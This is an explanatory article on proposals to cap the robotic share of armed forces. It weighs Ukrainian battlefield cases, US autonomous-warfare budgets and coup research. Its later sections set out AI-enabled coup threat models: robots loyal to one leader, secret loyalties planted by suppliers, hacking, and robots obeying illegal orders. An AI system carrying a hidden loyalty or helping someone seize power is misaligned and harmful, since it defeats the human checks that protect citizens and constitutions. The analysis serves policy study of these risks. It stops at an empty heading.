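# Limits on the share of armed forces made up of autonomous robots

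## Robotic forces and the idea of limiting their share

A limit on the share of armed forces made up of autonomous robots is a proposed rule that would cap combat units able to fight without human soldiers at a set proportion of a country's military. A country could adopt it as law or policy, or several countries could agree to it in a treaty. This kind of limit is a share cap, whereas an absolute ceiling limits the number of robotic units or weapons regardless of the size of the rest of the force.

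The main argument for limiting the robotic share of armed forces is that it would make it harder to take over a state by force. Anyone attempting this has so far needed soldiers willing to help, or at least to stand aside, and soldiers sometimes refuse. A leader, officer, supplier or intruder who controlled enough obedient machines might not need soldiers' cooperation. The main argument against a limit is that a rival country could build robotic units without one and gain a military advantage. The urgency of both concerns depends partly on how far armed forces have already moved toward machines that fight on their own.

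### Autonomous, remotely operated and robotic

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Laurent Gisel, head of the arms and conduct of hostilities unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, used nearly the same definition in remarks carried by Voice of America. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group on AI policy, says that weapons such as the Phalanx, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, and the Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area before it strikes, have had autonomous functions for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, can under set conditions select a target and fire without a person triggering each shot. Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so an engineer can trace why a given input led to a given shot. Newer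 systems use machine learning, in which developers train the software on data instead of writing out its rules. Nobody can reliably predict how such software will behave in conditions unlike its training data.

A remotely operated system is an uncrewed machine that a human steers and fires over a communications link. One example is the Ukrainian ground vehicle, armed with a machine-gun turret, that a soldier steers from a distance. News reports tend to call this vehicle a robot too, which is one reason claims about "robot armies" are hard to compare.

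A robotic combat unit is a military unit in which autonomous machines do the fighting in place of human soldiers. A unit that has an autonomous weapon is not necessarily robotic. The Phalanx, for example, fires by itself, but the ship that carries it needs a human crew. A company with several dozen of the Ukrainian ground vehicles and no riflemen would be a robotic combat unit if the vehicles had software that finds and engages targets.

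Remote control takes soldiers off the battlefield, but the force still needs them as pilots. If each machine needs a pilot, a large force needs a great many, and any of them can refuse to operate their machine. A robotic combat unit still needs people to give it orders and keep it running, but it needs fewer of them, and none has to fire on anyone. The domestic worry comes from this difference. John Severini (2026), a doctoral student in government at Georgetown University, writes in *War by Other Means* that draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny "are solved problems when robots predominate."

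War also pushes forces from remote control toward autonomy, because the link between operator and machine is vulnerable. Jamming is now widespread in Ukraine, and Severini notes that both armies have turned to lightweight fiber-optic cables, which keep a physical connection to the machine but limit its range and mobility. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, but it still considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a machine that loses its link must either continue on its own or stop operating. An army that buys remotely operated machines today therefore has a reason to make them autonomous later.

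### Three cases from the war in Ukraine

In December 2024 the 13th Khartiia Brigade of the Ukrainian National Guard attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Severini describes soldiers remotely piloting dozens of machines: ground vehicles with machine-gun turrets, aerial drones armed with grenades and assault rifles, and kamikaze drones. The machines overran the positions, cleared nearby mines and set up a defensive perimeter. The brigade gave up some of the spatial awareness and flexibility that infantry would have had, but it could lose only machines. Severini's essay is a political argument rather than a field report, so its tactical details call for some caution.

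Sixteen months later, on 14 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on social media that Russian troops had surrendered a position in an operation without infantry or Ukrainian losses. Voice of America describes it as the first time Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only ground robots and aerial drones, which is hard to reconcile with Severini's account of Lyptsi. Zelensky gave no further details, so the operators' role is unknown. An operation without infantry could still have had a human pilot controlling every machine, and the Lyptsi precedent makes that the more likely reading.

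The April operation fits a wider change in how ground robots are used. Until recently, according to Voice of America, the Ukrainian army used them mostly to carry supplies to forward positions, evacuate the wounded, and lay or clear mines. They now take part in direct combat more often. In January 2026, media reported that Ukrainian forces had captured three Russian soldiers in the Zaporizhzhia area with one ground robot.

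In the third case, a Russian drone struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. An opinion article, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, relays New York Times reporting that Ukrainian investigators and other experts found an Nvidia Jetson Orin (a small commercial computer suited to machine vision) and an onboard AI system in the wreckage. The drone could operate without parts for remote piloting. People had programmed it to fly toward the area, and the software then reportedly chose what to hit. If so, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. It is uncertain that the software chose the target, because the evidence comes from an examination of debris, partly by officials of a country at war with the drone's owner. The strike would not be an isolated case,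 since Severini writes that both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones and that these have killed combatants.

A robotic combat unit would consist entirely of machines, as the assault force at Lyptsi did, and would choose its own targets, as the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did. But people controlled the machines at Lyptsi, and the drone was a single munition on a mission that people had set. No formation of autonomous machines took and held ground in either case.

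Armies will not all close that gap at the same speed. Severini treats the choice between soldiers and machines as a trade-off between labour and capital. He argues that because Ukraine is short of people, even robots inferior to infantry are worth buying. Russia can still mobilise large reserves and has poorer access to advanced microelectronics, so it may forgo more advanced robotic soldiers. By this reasoning, a wealthy country with recruiting trouble would have the strongest motive to let its robotic share grow, whether or not its machines fought better than its soldiers.

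### The Pentagon's money for autonomous warfare

In 2023 the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. It stalled amid criticism from Congress, with no permanent home and no consistent funding, and in late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Defense One, 2026). The group's director, Marks (2026), told senators in March 2026 that it was working "to prove out a new way of warfare." The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard that month that the group leads on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort called Drone Dominance concentrates on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera.

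The group's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Part of the increase seems to come from a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines oversight for the first time, with $53.6 billion for "all unmanned efforts" from procurement to training and maintenance.

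Nor does all of the money buy robots that fight. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* divides the $53.6 billion, which it places under the Drone Dominance label, as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
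| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money goes to buying uncrewed machines, and more than a quarter pays for defence against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has still said the money would take the Pentagon from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions.

Congress had not approved most of the request by early December 2026. The administration placed the $53.6 billion in a $350 billion reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. In its regular spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee provided only $1 billion for the group. The Senate committee's draft would add $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Senate appropriators objected to both the amount and the use of one-time funding. They argued in the Senate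 Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on drones and other areas depends on steady annual increases and that one-time funding will not achieve it alone. The latest report, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, described reconciliation as apparently at a dead end, with a government shutdown deadline of 11 December approaching.

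Even the House figure would give the group more than four times its previous budget. The robotic share of the force could grow even if Congress refuses the reconciliation money. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that without that money the department would weigh giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for low-cost drones and autonomous systems.

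### A command for robots

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed services, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Earlier in the year he had described a more modest "sub-unified command" to a House committee, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The target date for the new command is 1 October 2027. Until then an interim team, Project Agincourt, is to prepare for it and test a form of procurement in which operators, engineers and companies work in short development cycles. Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and massed cheap ones, a phrase quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star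 command for autonomous warfare* (2026), and does not propose to replace the existing arsenal.

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the command "remains a concept". The president can establish a combatant command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may require legislation. A senior Pentagon official said on 14 October that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare within US Special Operations Command was absorbing the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, which cites Breaking Defense.

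Senators had proposed a similar body before Hegseth's September speech. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18-9 for a defence policy bill that would let the Pentagon set up a separate combatant command for autonomous systems, as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Under Section 917 of the bill, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. Only the Senate's version contains the provision. Negotiators were still working on the final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

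Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, presents the command as a way to standardise how all the services use unmanned systems in combat. The critics quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* object mostly on bureaucratic grounds, saying the command would add another headquarters, duplicate work, and lobby for more robots. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute doubts that central control suits machines that will often be part of a soldier's personal equipment. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center argues that an enemy will find ways to disrupt a robotic force, and that by then the military will have lost the skills to fight without it. None of the critics in the article asks who could use such a force against its own country.

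The US Army has come closest to planning robotic combat units. Acting Secretary of the Army Adam Telle issued guidance on 1 October 2026 on the subject. According to the National Law Review's summary, it calls for autonomous force structure in aviation, armour, fires (artillery and missiles), engineer and other formations, and for faster fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal 2028. It also calls for teams of crewed and uncrewed machines, so soldiers would remain in at least some of these formations.

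### Predicted and planned shares

Mark Milley, a retired general and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the best-known forecast of a robotic share. He said in July 2024 that robots and other smart machinery would make up as much as a third of the US military within 10 to 15 years, or between 2034 and 2039. He expected the number of human troops to fall as this happened and other countries to design their forces in a similar way. He added that the country that makes the best military use of these technologies would have a very significant and "potentially decisive" advantage. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* does not specify what he was counting, which could be units, vehicles, or machines and people combined. Milley also said that he leaned toward keeping humans in the loop, so the robots in his forecast would not necessarily be autonomous.

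The British government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set out a "20-40-40" equipment mix for the army: 20 percent crewed platforms, 40 percent reusable platforms such as drones that survive repeated missions, and 40 percent consumables, including shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones. This does not mean that 80 percent of the army would be robotic, because artillery shells are not robots, a reusable drone may have a pilot, and the formula leaves out the number of soldiers.

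The American budget figures measure spending. The $54.6 billion request is just under 4 percent of a total defence request of about $1.45 trillion. Yet the Drone Dominance initiative set out in December 2025 to buy roughly 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or about $3,000 each. Those drones would outnumber almost everything else the Pentagon buys while making up very little of its spending. The counting rules therefore matter greatly to any cap, because a government could truthfully report a robotic share close to zero or well over half for the same force, depending on what it counts. Milley's third, the British formula and the Pentagon's budget figures also mix machines that need an operator with machines that do not, and only the latter could form the units that a share cap would limit.

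## How human soldiers restrain a seizure of power

The argument for capping the share of robots in armed forces assumes that human soldiers make it harder to seize a state. That assumption is open to doubt, because soldiers have carried out most of the coups on record. But soldiers can also restrain coups, because a small group usually starts one and its success depends on how the other soldiers respond.

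### What a plotter needs from soldiers

A coup plotter needs some troops to act and the rest not to intervene. Those who act detain the leader, occupy the broadcaster and the ministries, and stop lawmakers from meeting. The rest usually far outnumber them, and most learn of the coup only after it has begun.

Soldiers can obstruct a seizure of power at every stage. Anyone the plotters approach can report them, so recruiting more people strengthens the plot but also raises the risk of a leak. Units ordered to take part can refuse, or they can take the less dangerous course of moving slowly or asking for the order in writing. Units outside the plot can fight back. The prospect of this resistance may deter plotters from trying, because failure can mean prison or death. This deterrent effect is hard to measure because there is no record of coups that nobody attempted.

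Coups can succeed with little active support if other soldiers do nothing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that a few battalions have been enough to overthrow governments when they could keep other forces from intervening. Those forces may stay out because they fear bloodshed, because the plotters have intimidated key people, because the coup seems popular, or because nobody understands what is happening until it is too late. According to the paper, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

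The leader of an executive coup is a sitting head of government, who already commands the armed forces and does not need to recruit in secret. Soldiers then have to recognise that an order from their lawful superior is unlawful, often within hours and with little information.

### Coups as coordination problems

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains whether coups succeed or fail by what soldiers expect one another to do. He compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He used the interviews to reconstruct several coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of the book.

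Singh treats coups as what game theory calls coordination games, situations in which each person does best by doing what the others do. He rejects two more familiar explanations, that the side with more military power wins, as in a battle, and that the side with more support wins, as in an election. Officers in the middle of a coup cannot easily tell whether it will succeed, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous it is for them to pick the wrong side. They may also fear that resistance will start a civil war. Most of them therefore try to join whichever side they think will win.

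A simple version of the game shows how much these expectations matter. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Joining a coup that wins brings a gain *g*, and joining one that fails brings a punishment *c*. Staying loyal costs the officer *d*, the price of a purge, if the coup wins, and nothing if it fails. The officer does better by joining when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *d* + *g*).

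With illustrative values of 6 for *c*, 3 for *d* and 1 for *g*, the officer joins only if the chance of success seems higher than 60 percent. A moral objection to taking part can be counted as a further loss *k*, which raises the threshold to (*c* + *k*) / (*c* + *d* + *g*). If *k* is 2, the officer needs to be more than 80 percent sure of success. If *k* is 4, the officer refuses even when certain of success. A plotter who cannot change officers' principles can still win over those with weak objections by making success look certain.

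Coup plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook's review of his work. They often seize the main radio station, because every officer then hears the announcement and knows that the others have heard it too. Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often.

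His interviews suggest that moral and political objections usually carried little weight. According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers he interviewed said their own political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They said that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers led them to choose the side more likely to win. Former participants may misremember or embellish their motives, though one would expect them to exaggerate how principled they were.

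The same logic can prevent coups. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived earlier attempts, officers know that it is fairly strong. They may then not rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects that the others won't. The model has other equilibria, so this stability is not guaranteed.

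The share of coups that fail, about half, does not measure how often armies stop plotters, because it leaves out those who give up before trying. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), a theoretical working paper, argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk. The success rate therefore reflects the odds that plotters will accept, and it would stay near one half even if nearly all potential plotters gave up. Capozza observes that the rate has barely moved as attempts have become rarer. In his model, a faction's weight comes from its arms, its place in the chain of command and its closeness to the seat of power, and adding people does not increase it.

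### Moscow, Seoul and Beijing

In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. They sent tanks into Moscow on 19 August. With their rank and firepower, they should have won easily, but they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. He climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced the takeover, and state television showed this on the news that evening.

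Anyone in the army could now see that the outcome was in doubt. Some tank crews joined Yeltsin's side, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to lead the planned assault on the parliament. Three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles on the night of 20 August, and the next day the defence minister withdrew the troops. The coup had collapsed within three days of starting. The episode fits Singh's theory well, since the plotters commanded the army but failed to make their victory look inevitable. Officers who later described their refusal had good reason to stress their principles once the coup had failed, so it is hard to tell whether they refused on principle or because they doubted the coup would succeed.

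In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted an executive coup when he declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. A military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. Special forces flew to the Assembly by helicopter, but they arrived late because an officer in the command responsible for Seoul's airspace withheld clearance when nobody would explain the flight's purpose. The troops broke in through the windows. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law at about one in the morning, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

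Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon had telephoned him and ordered him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he did not carry out the order. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. Another officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

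These soldiers didn't need to mutiny to give the lawmakers time to meet; they did it through a delay of less than an hour and some half-hearted work. This is probably the clearest recent example of the restraint that a robotic force might lack. It came from people at several levels of the army, most of whom never openly disobeyed.

The restraint failed in Beijing in 1989, though this was an established government using its army to stay in power against mass protests, not a coup. In May, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the capital to enforce martial law. Crowds blocked the first units that tried to enter, and these pulled back. The leadership replaced Xu, whom a military court later sentenced to five years in prison, and brought in units from several regions. The 38th Group Army went in under other officers, and on the night of 3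 June its soldiers were among the troops who fired on civilians while advancing toward Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

Xu's refusal was at least as principled as any in Moscow or Seoul, and he suffered more for it. It changed little because his superiors could replace him and too few other commanders followed his example. One person's refusal restrains a government only if enough others also refuse, or if nobody can replace that person in time.

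### How often coups happen and how small they can be

Coups were a common way to change governments between 1950 and 2000. Lawfare, reviewing Singh's data, reports that at least one coup attempt took place during that period in 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 76 percent in North Africa and the Middle East, 67 percent in Latin America and 50 percent in Asia.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled the other widely used dataset, which lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Their definition leaves out executive coups, in which the sitting leader seizes power, so the figures don't measure how often soldiers have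 stopped a president like Yoon.

Coups have become less common since then, but they have not disappeared. The political scientist Erica De Bruin noted in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that there were attempts in Mali, Niger, Guinea, Chad, Sudan and Myanmar in 2021 alone.

Some successful coups have involved very few people. Davidson and his co-authors take three examples from De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*:

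| Country | Soldiers | Leader overthrown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon, 1964 | about 150 | Léon M'ba | reversed by French troops within days |
| Dahomey (now Benin), 1967 | 60 | Christophe Soglo | successful |
| Ghana, 1981 | 10 | Hilla Limann | successful |

Davidson and colleagues wrongly date the Gabon coup to 1963 and call it a success. Gabonese soldiers deposed M'ba in February 1964, and French paratroopers toppled the new government on the night of 19 February and restored him. The coup therefore failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The South African writer Ruth First used Gabon as her example of outside forces restoring a government that forces within the state had overthrown. The Dahomey case is better supported, since Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* also lists a successful coup there on 17 December 1967.

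These numbers include only the soldiers who carried out the first moves, after which the rest of the army accepted the result, so they do not show that 60 soldiers can defeat an army. In Gabon, the plotters faced little resistance at home but could not stop a foreign force whose commanders had no reason to go along with them. Small coups suggest that a modest robotic force could begin a takeover if everyone else stood aside, which matters when choosing the threshold for any cap.

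### Counterbalancing

Many rulers have tried to protect themselves from coups by counterbalancing, which means keeping separate armed forces, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, outside the regular chain of command so that one force can resist a coup by another. De Bruin has done the most detailed work on whether this succeeds. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, recording who supervised each force, how it was equipped and where it was deployed. Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, but she also included those who lost power.

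*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) reported that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with separate armed forces. De Bruin then studied sixteen coup attempts to find out why. The evidence pointed more strongly to members of the other forces having a reason to fight, since a new regime might demote them or disband their units. There was less support for the explanation that separate forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate because their commanders rarely meet. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, and across the wider data the strength of the military was only weakly linked to whether a coup succeeded.

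This finding supports the claim that human soldiers restrain coups. It also indicates that soldiers in a rival force resist largely to protect their own positions. A ruler can create this restraint deliberately, without depending on anyone's principles.

Counterbalancing has serious drawbacks. It did not reduce the number of coup attempts in De Bruin's data, and an attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. She argues that regular soldiers resent the new force, but concedes that she cannot rule out the opposite explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already fear a coup. New militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of an attempt, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant association.

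A coup attempt is also more likely to escalate into civil war where an armed counterweight exists. De Bruin compares a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with one in 1965 that turned into a civil war. She also cites research which found that measures to prevent coups can weaken an army on the battlefield and give security forces incentives to repress civilians.

De Bruin's results may not apply to every country or every kind of takeover. She studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. After the attempts to keep Donald Trump in power, she said she should have been more explicit about what her research implied for such cases. Jonathan Powell found in his doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing was effective at preventing coups, a more favourable result than hers. But coup-proofing covers more than counterbalancing,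 so the two findings need not conflict.

### Conscience as a check on despotism

Jason Jordan writes in *The Deepest Check to Despotism* that "the personal conscience of a nation's soldiery represents the deepest check to despotism." His evidence is that rulers have long tried to get around this check by recruiting guards from outside the society they were to control, such as the Swiss Guards of the French kings, the Ottoman Janissaries and the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors. These men were loyal to their paymaster and had few ties to the public. Jordan regards an army of machines as the most complete form of the same practice.

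The French example supports Jordan. In July 1789 many soldiers of the French Guards, a regiment recruited at home, joined the Paris crowd that took the Bastille. In August 1792 the Swiss Guards fought to defend the royal palace, and most of them died. But outsiders have not always obeyed. Janissaries deposed and killed Sultan Osman II in 1622, and the Mamluks, another of Jordan's examples, overthrew the Ayyubid dynasty that had bought and trained them as slave soldiers. Cutting soldiers' ties to the public may have made them more willing to repress it, but they still had ambitions of their own.

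Jordan also doubts that states will ever field fully autonomous robots. He argues that governments already use propaganda to make their soldiers behave like machines, and that they would fear what independent robots "might not do". His prediction assumes that autonomous machines would form their own judgments. A weapon that chooses its targets within a mission set by its owner has much narrower autonomy, and the war in Ukraine suggests that governments are willing to use such weapons.

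Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in 2026. When Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him what would prevent AI from becoming a tool of authoritarian takeover inside a democracy, Amodei said he was worried about swarms of autonomous drones. He said constitutional protections in the military depend on the idea that there are "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders" (quoted in Salon, *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits*, 2026). Fully autonomous weapons would not necessarily offer that protection.

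In an essay published early in 2026, Anthropic's CEO wrote of a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", which UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* lists among the essay's more troubling passages. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports his warning that a very small group, or even one leader, could in theory control 10 million drones if people handle the technology badly. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he spoke of "a large army of drones or robots that can operate without any human oversight", with no soldiers to decide whom to shoot.

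Amodei sees legitimate uses for these weapons in defending democracy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, but his main concern is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". He made several of these statements during a dispute with the Pentagon. CBS News recorded the interview in *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons, so Amodei was also defending a business decision.

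Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, responded to critics of autonomous weapons in Duncan's (2026) *Killer robots are on the horizon*. He said such weapons would move the last point of human responsibility but not remove it, at least under Pentagon policy, because a commander would still decide to use force and would need legal clearance. This addresses who is accountable, but Amodei's concern is how many people have to agree. An accountable commander with autonomous weapons can make the same unlawful decision as one with ten thousand soldiers, but would have far fewer people to persuade.

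Even so, his argument depends less on soldiers' conscience than his wording suggests. People have only sometimes disobeyed illegal orders, as Beijing shows. But a soldier who refuses out of fear of prison, loyalty to a rival unit or doubt that the coup will succeed obstructs a plotter just as much as one who refuses on principle.

### Armies as the source of coups

The strongest evidence against relying on soldiers is that soldiers carry out coups. Officers who stage a coup disobey the government they are supposed to serve, so soldiers' readiness to follow their own judgment can endanger a constitution as well as protect it. Machines that always obeyed the lawful government would not plot against it or resent a new presidential guard.

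How much robots would reduce the risk of a coup depends on who starts it. Singh distinguishes coups by top officers, by the middle ranks and by low-level soldiers. Replacing infantry with robots would remove most of the people who could stage a mutiny from below, but the generals and the head of government would remain, and coups from the top succeed most often. Any of these leaders who gained control of the robots would also face fewer subordinates able to refuse orders.

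Human soldiers have also committed atrocities. American troops killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, although Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saved a group of survivors by landing between them and the soldiers and having them flown to safety. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys from Srebrenica. One of the executioners, Dražen Erdemović, told a United Nations tribunal that he had objected but took part in the shooting after his superiors told him to shoot or stand with the victims. Moral restraint seems weakest when soldiers see the victims as outsiders and when each soldier faces the order alone.

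The evidence therefore supports the claim that takeovers are risky because a plotter needs many people, whose choices depend on one another, to cooperate or stand aside. It gives little support to the broader idea that soldiers can be trusted to refuse on principle. The effect of replacing soldiers with obedient machines would also differ between countries. Where junior officers regularly overthrow governments, it could remove a real source of coups. In an established democracy, where the army almost never moves against the government, it would remove only a small danger, and a leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would have fewer people like the officers in Seoul to worry about.

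## How automated forces could remove that restraint

A plotter with enough obedient machines might not need to win over soldiers. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways someone might gain control of them. A leader could insist on a command structure in which the machines answer to one person, a supplier could program them with a hidden loyalty, an intruder could hack them, or a small group could secretly build a force of its own. The first three methods depend on combat robots already in service, but the fourth does not require the army to have any. A cap on robots' share of the armed forces would therefore do much more against the first three than against the fourth.

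### What the argument assumes

The analysis comes from Forethought, a research institute where Davidson works. He and his co-authors assume AI will surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They also assume AI will control robots and drones well enough to fully replace human soldiers. They acknowledged in April 2025 that AI at the time was far from this capable.

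Their argument concerns the number of AI workers as well as their skill. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ computing operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ / 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ / 10¹³) human-equivalent workers. They favour the upper end, but a range this wide is little more than a guess. Even 1 million would be a large workforce, given that about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

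Several heads of AI companies expected AI to reach this level within five or ten years, while the median estimates in a 2023 survey of researchers ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

"Loyalty" in this argument means whose orders or interests the software puts first. With a singular loyalty, the designers openly make the AI obey one person or a small group. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or institution the AI is supposed to serve. Another concern in the argument is exclusive access, in which a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Those few people could use it to find legal loopholes, conceal loyalties, break into military systems or design weapons.

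### A command structure that favours one person

The head of state is best placed to demand that military robots be loyal to them alone, because in many countries they already command the armed forces. A senior officer could also try this. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order.

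Such an order would bypass the people who might have refused or delayed it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said he expected that a president would use no more force than necessary, to keep an appearance of legitimacy. In his scenario, the president might order drones to clear a protest that soldiers would have left alone, and then ignore the courts and the legislature more and more openly as people realised that nobody could stop him.

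A president would not need brilliant advice from AI for this, Davidson added, because the plan is obvious. The robots would only have to fight well enough and obey. This makes a biased command structure the least speculative of the four dangers, and a share cap would directly limit it.

A plotter might not need to control most of the robots. Davidson suggested in the interview that controlling 10 percent of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He offered the number as an illustration, not an estimate. A leader could also use a biased command structure just to keep robotic units from opposing a coup by others. So a cap of 20 or 30 percent would not rule out a takeover by a robotic minority. But most of the force would still be human, and a plotter would again have to worry about how those soldiers would respond.

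This path could fail if legislators, judges or officers blocked the command structure before the robots entered service. It could also fail because nobody knew how the robots would behave in a coup. The authors think militaries are unlikely to deploy robots trained to take part in one. They think it more likely that the training would not have covered the situation, so a plotter could not be sure the robots would obey. A leader with exclusive access to advanced AI might be able to reduce that risk by testing the robots beforehand.

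### When the law and the leader conflict

One answer is to build robots that refuse illegal orders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for using it lawfully. A robot without an operator would have to judge for itself whether an order was legal, often when officials disagreed about what the law required.

Davidson and colleagues describe several reasons a machine might not refuse an illegal order. Commanders may not trust it to judge legality in combat. It usually has less information than a soldier about what is happening in the country, so a leader could mislead it with false reports. If its developers trained it to follow the letter of the law, it might accept a loophole that human officers would dismiss. A leader with enough computing power could also search for the arguments most likely to make it comply.

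Davidson thinks current US law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president as commander-in-chief. He believes the Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but was not written with robots in mind. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that American courts tend to give more weight to the text than to the intent behind it. The two were not offering a legal analysis, but they point to a real gap between the oath a soldier takes and the instructions a developer writes for a robot.

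In the South Korean case, robots' behaviour would have depended on the rule their designers chose. Robots programmed to obey President Yoon until a court ruled otherwise would have obeyed him on the night he declared martial law. Robots that stopped whenever an order's legality was in dispute would have stayed out of the National Assembly, but they would not have defended it. An enemy could also disable them by creating a legal dispute. Robots that made their own decisions could have refused Yoon, but they might also refuse a lawful order in wartime, and the company that trained them would gain influence over national defence.

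### Robots with a hidden loyalty

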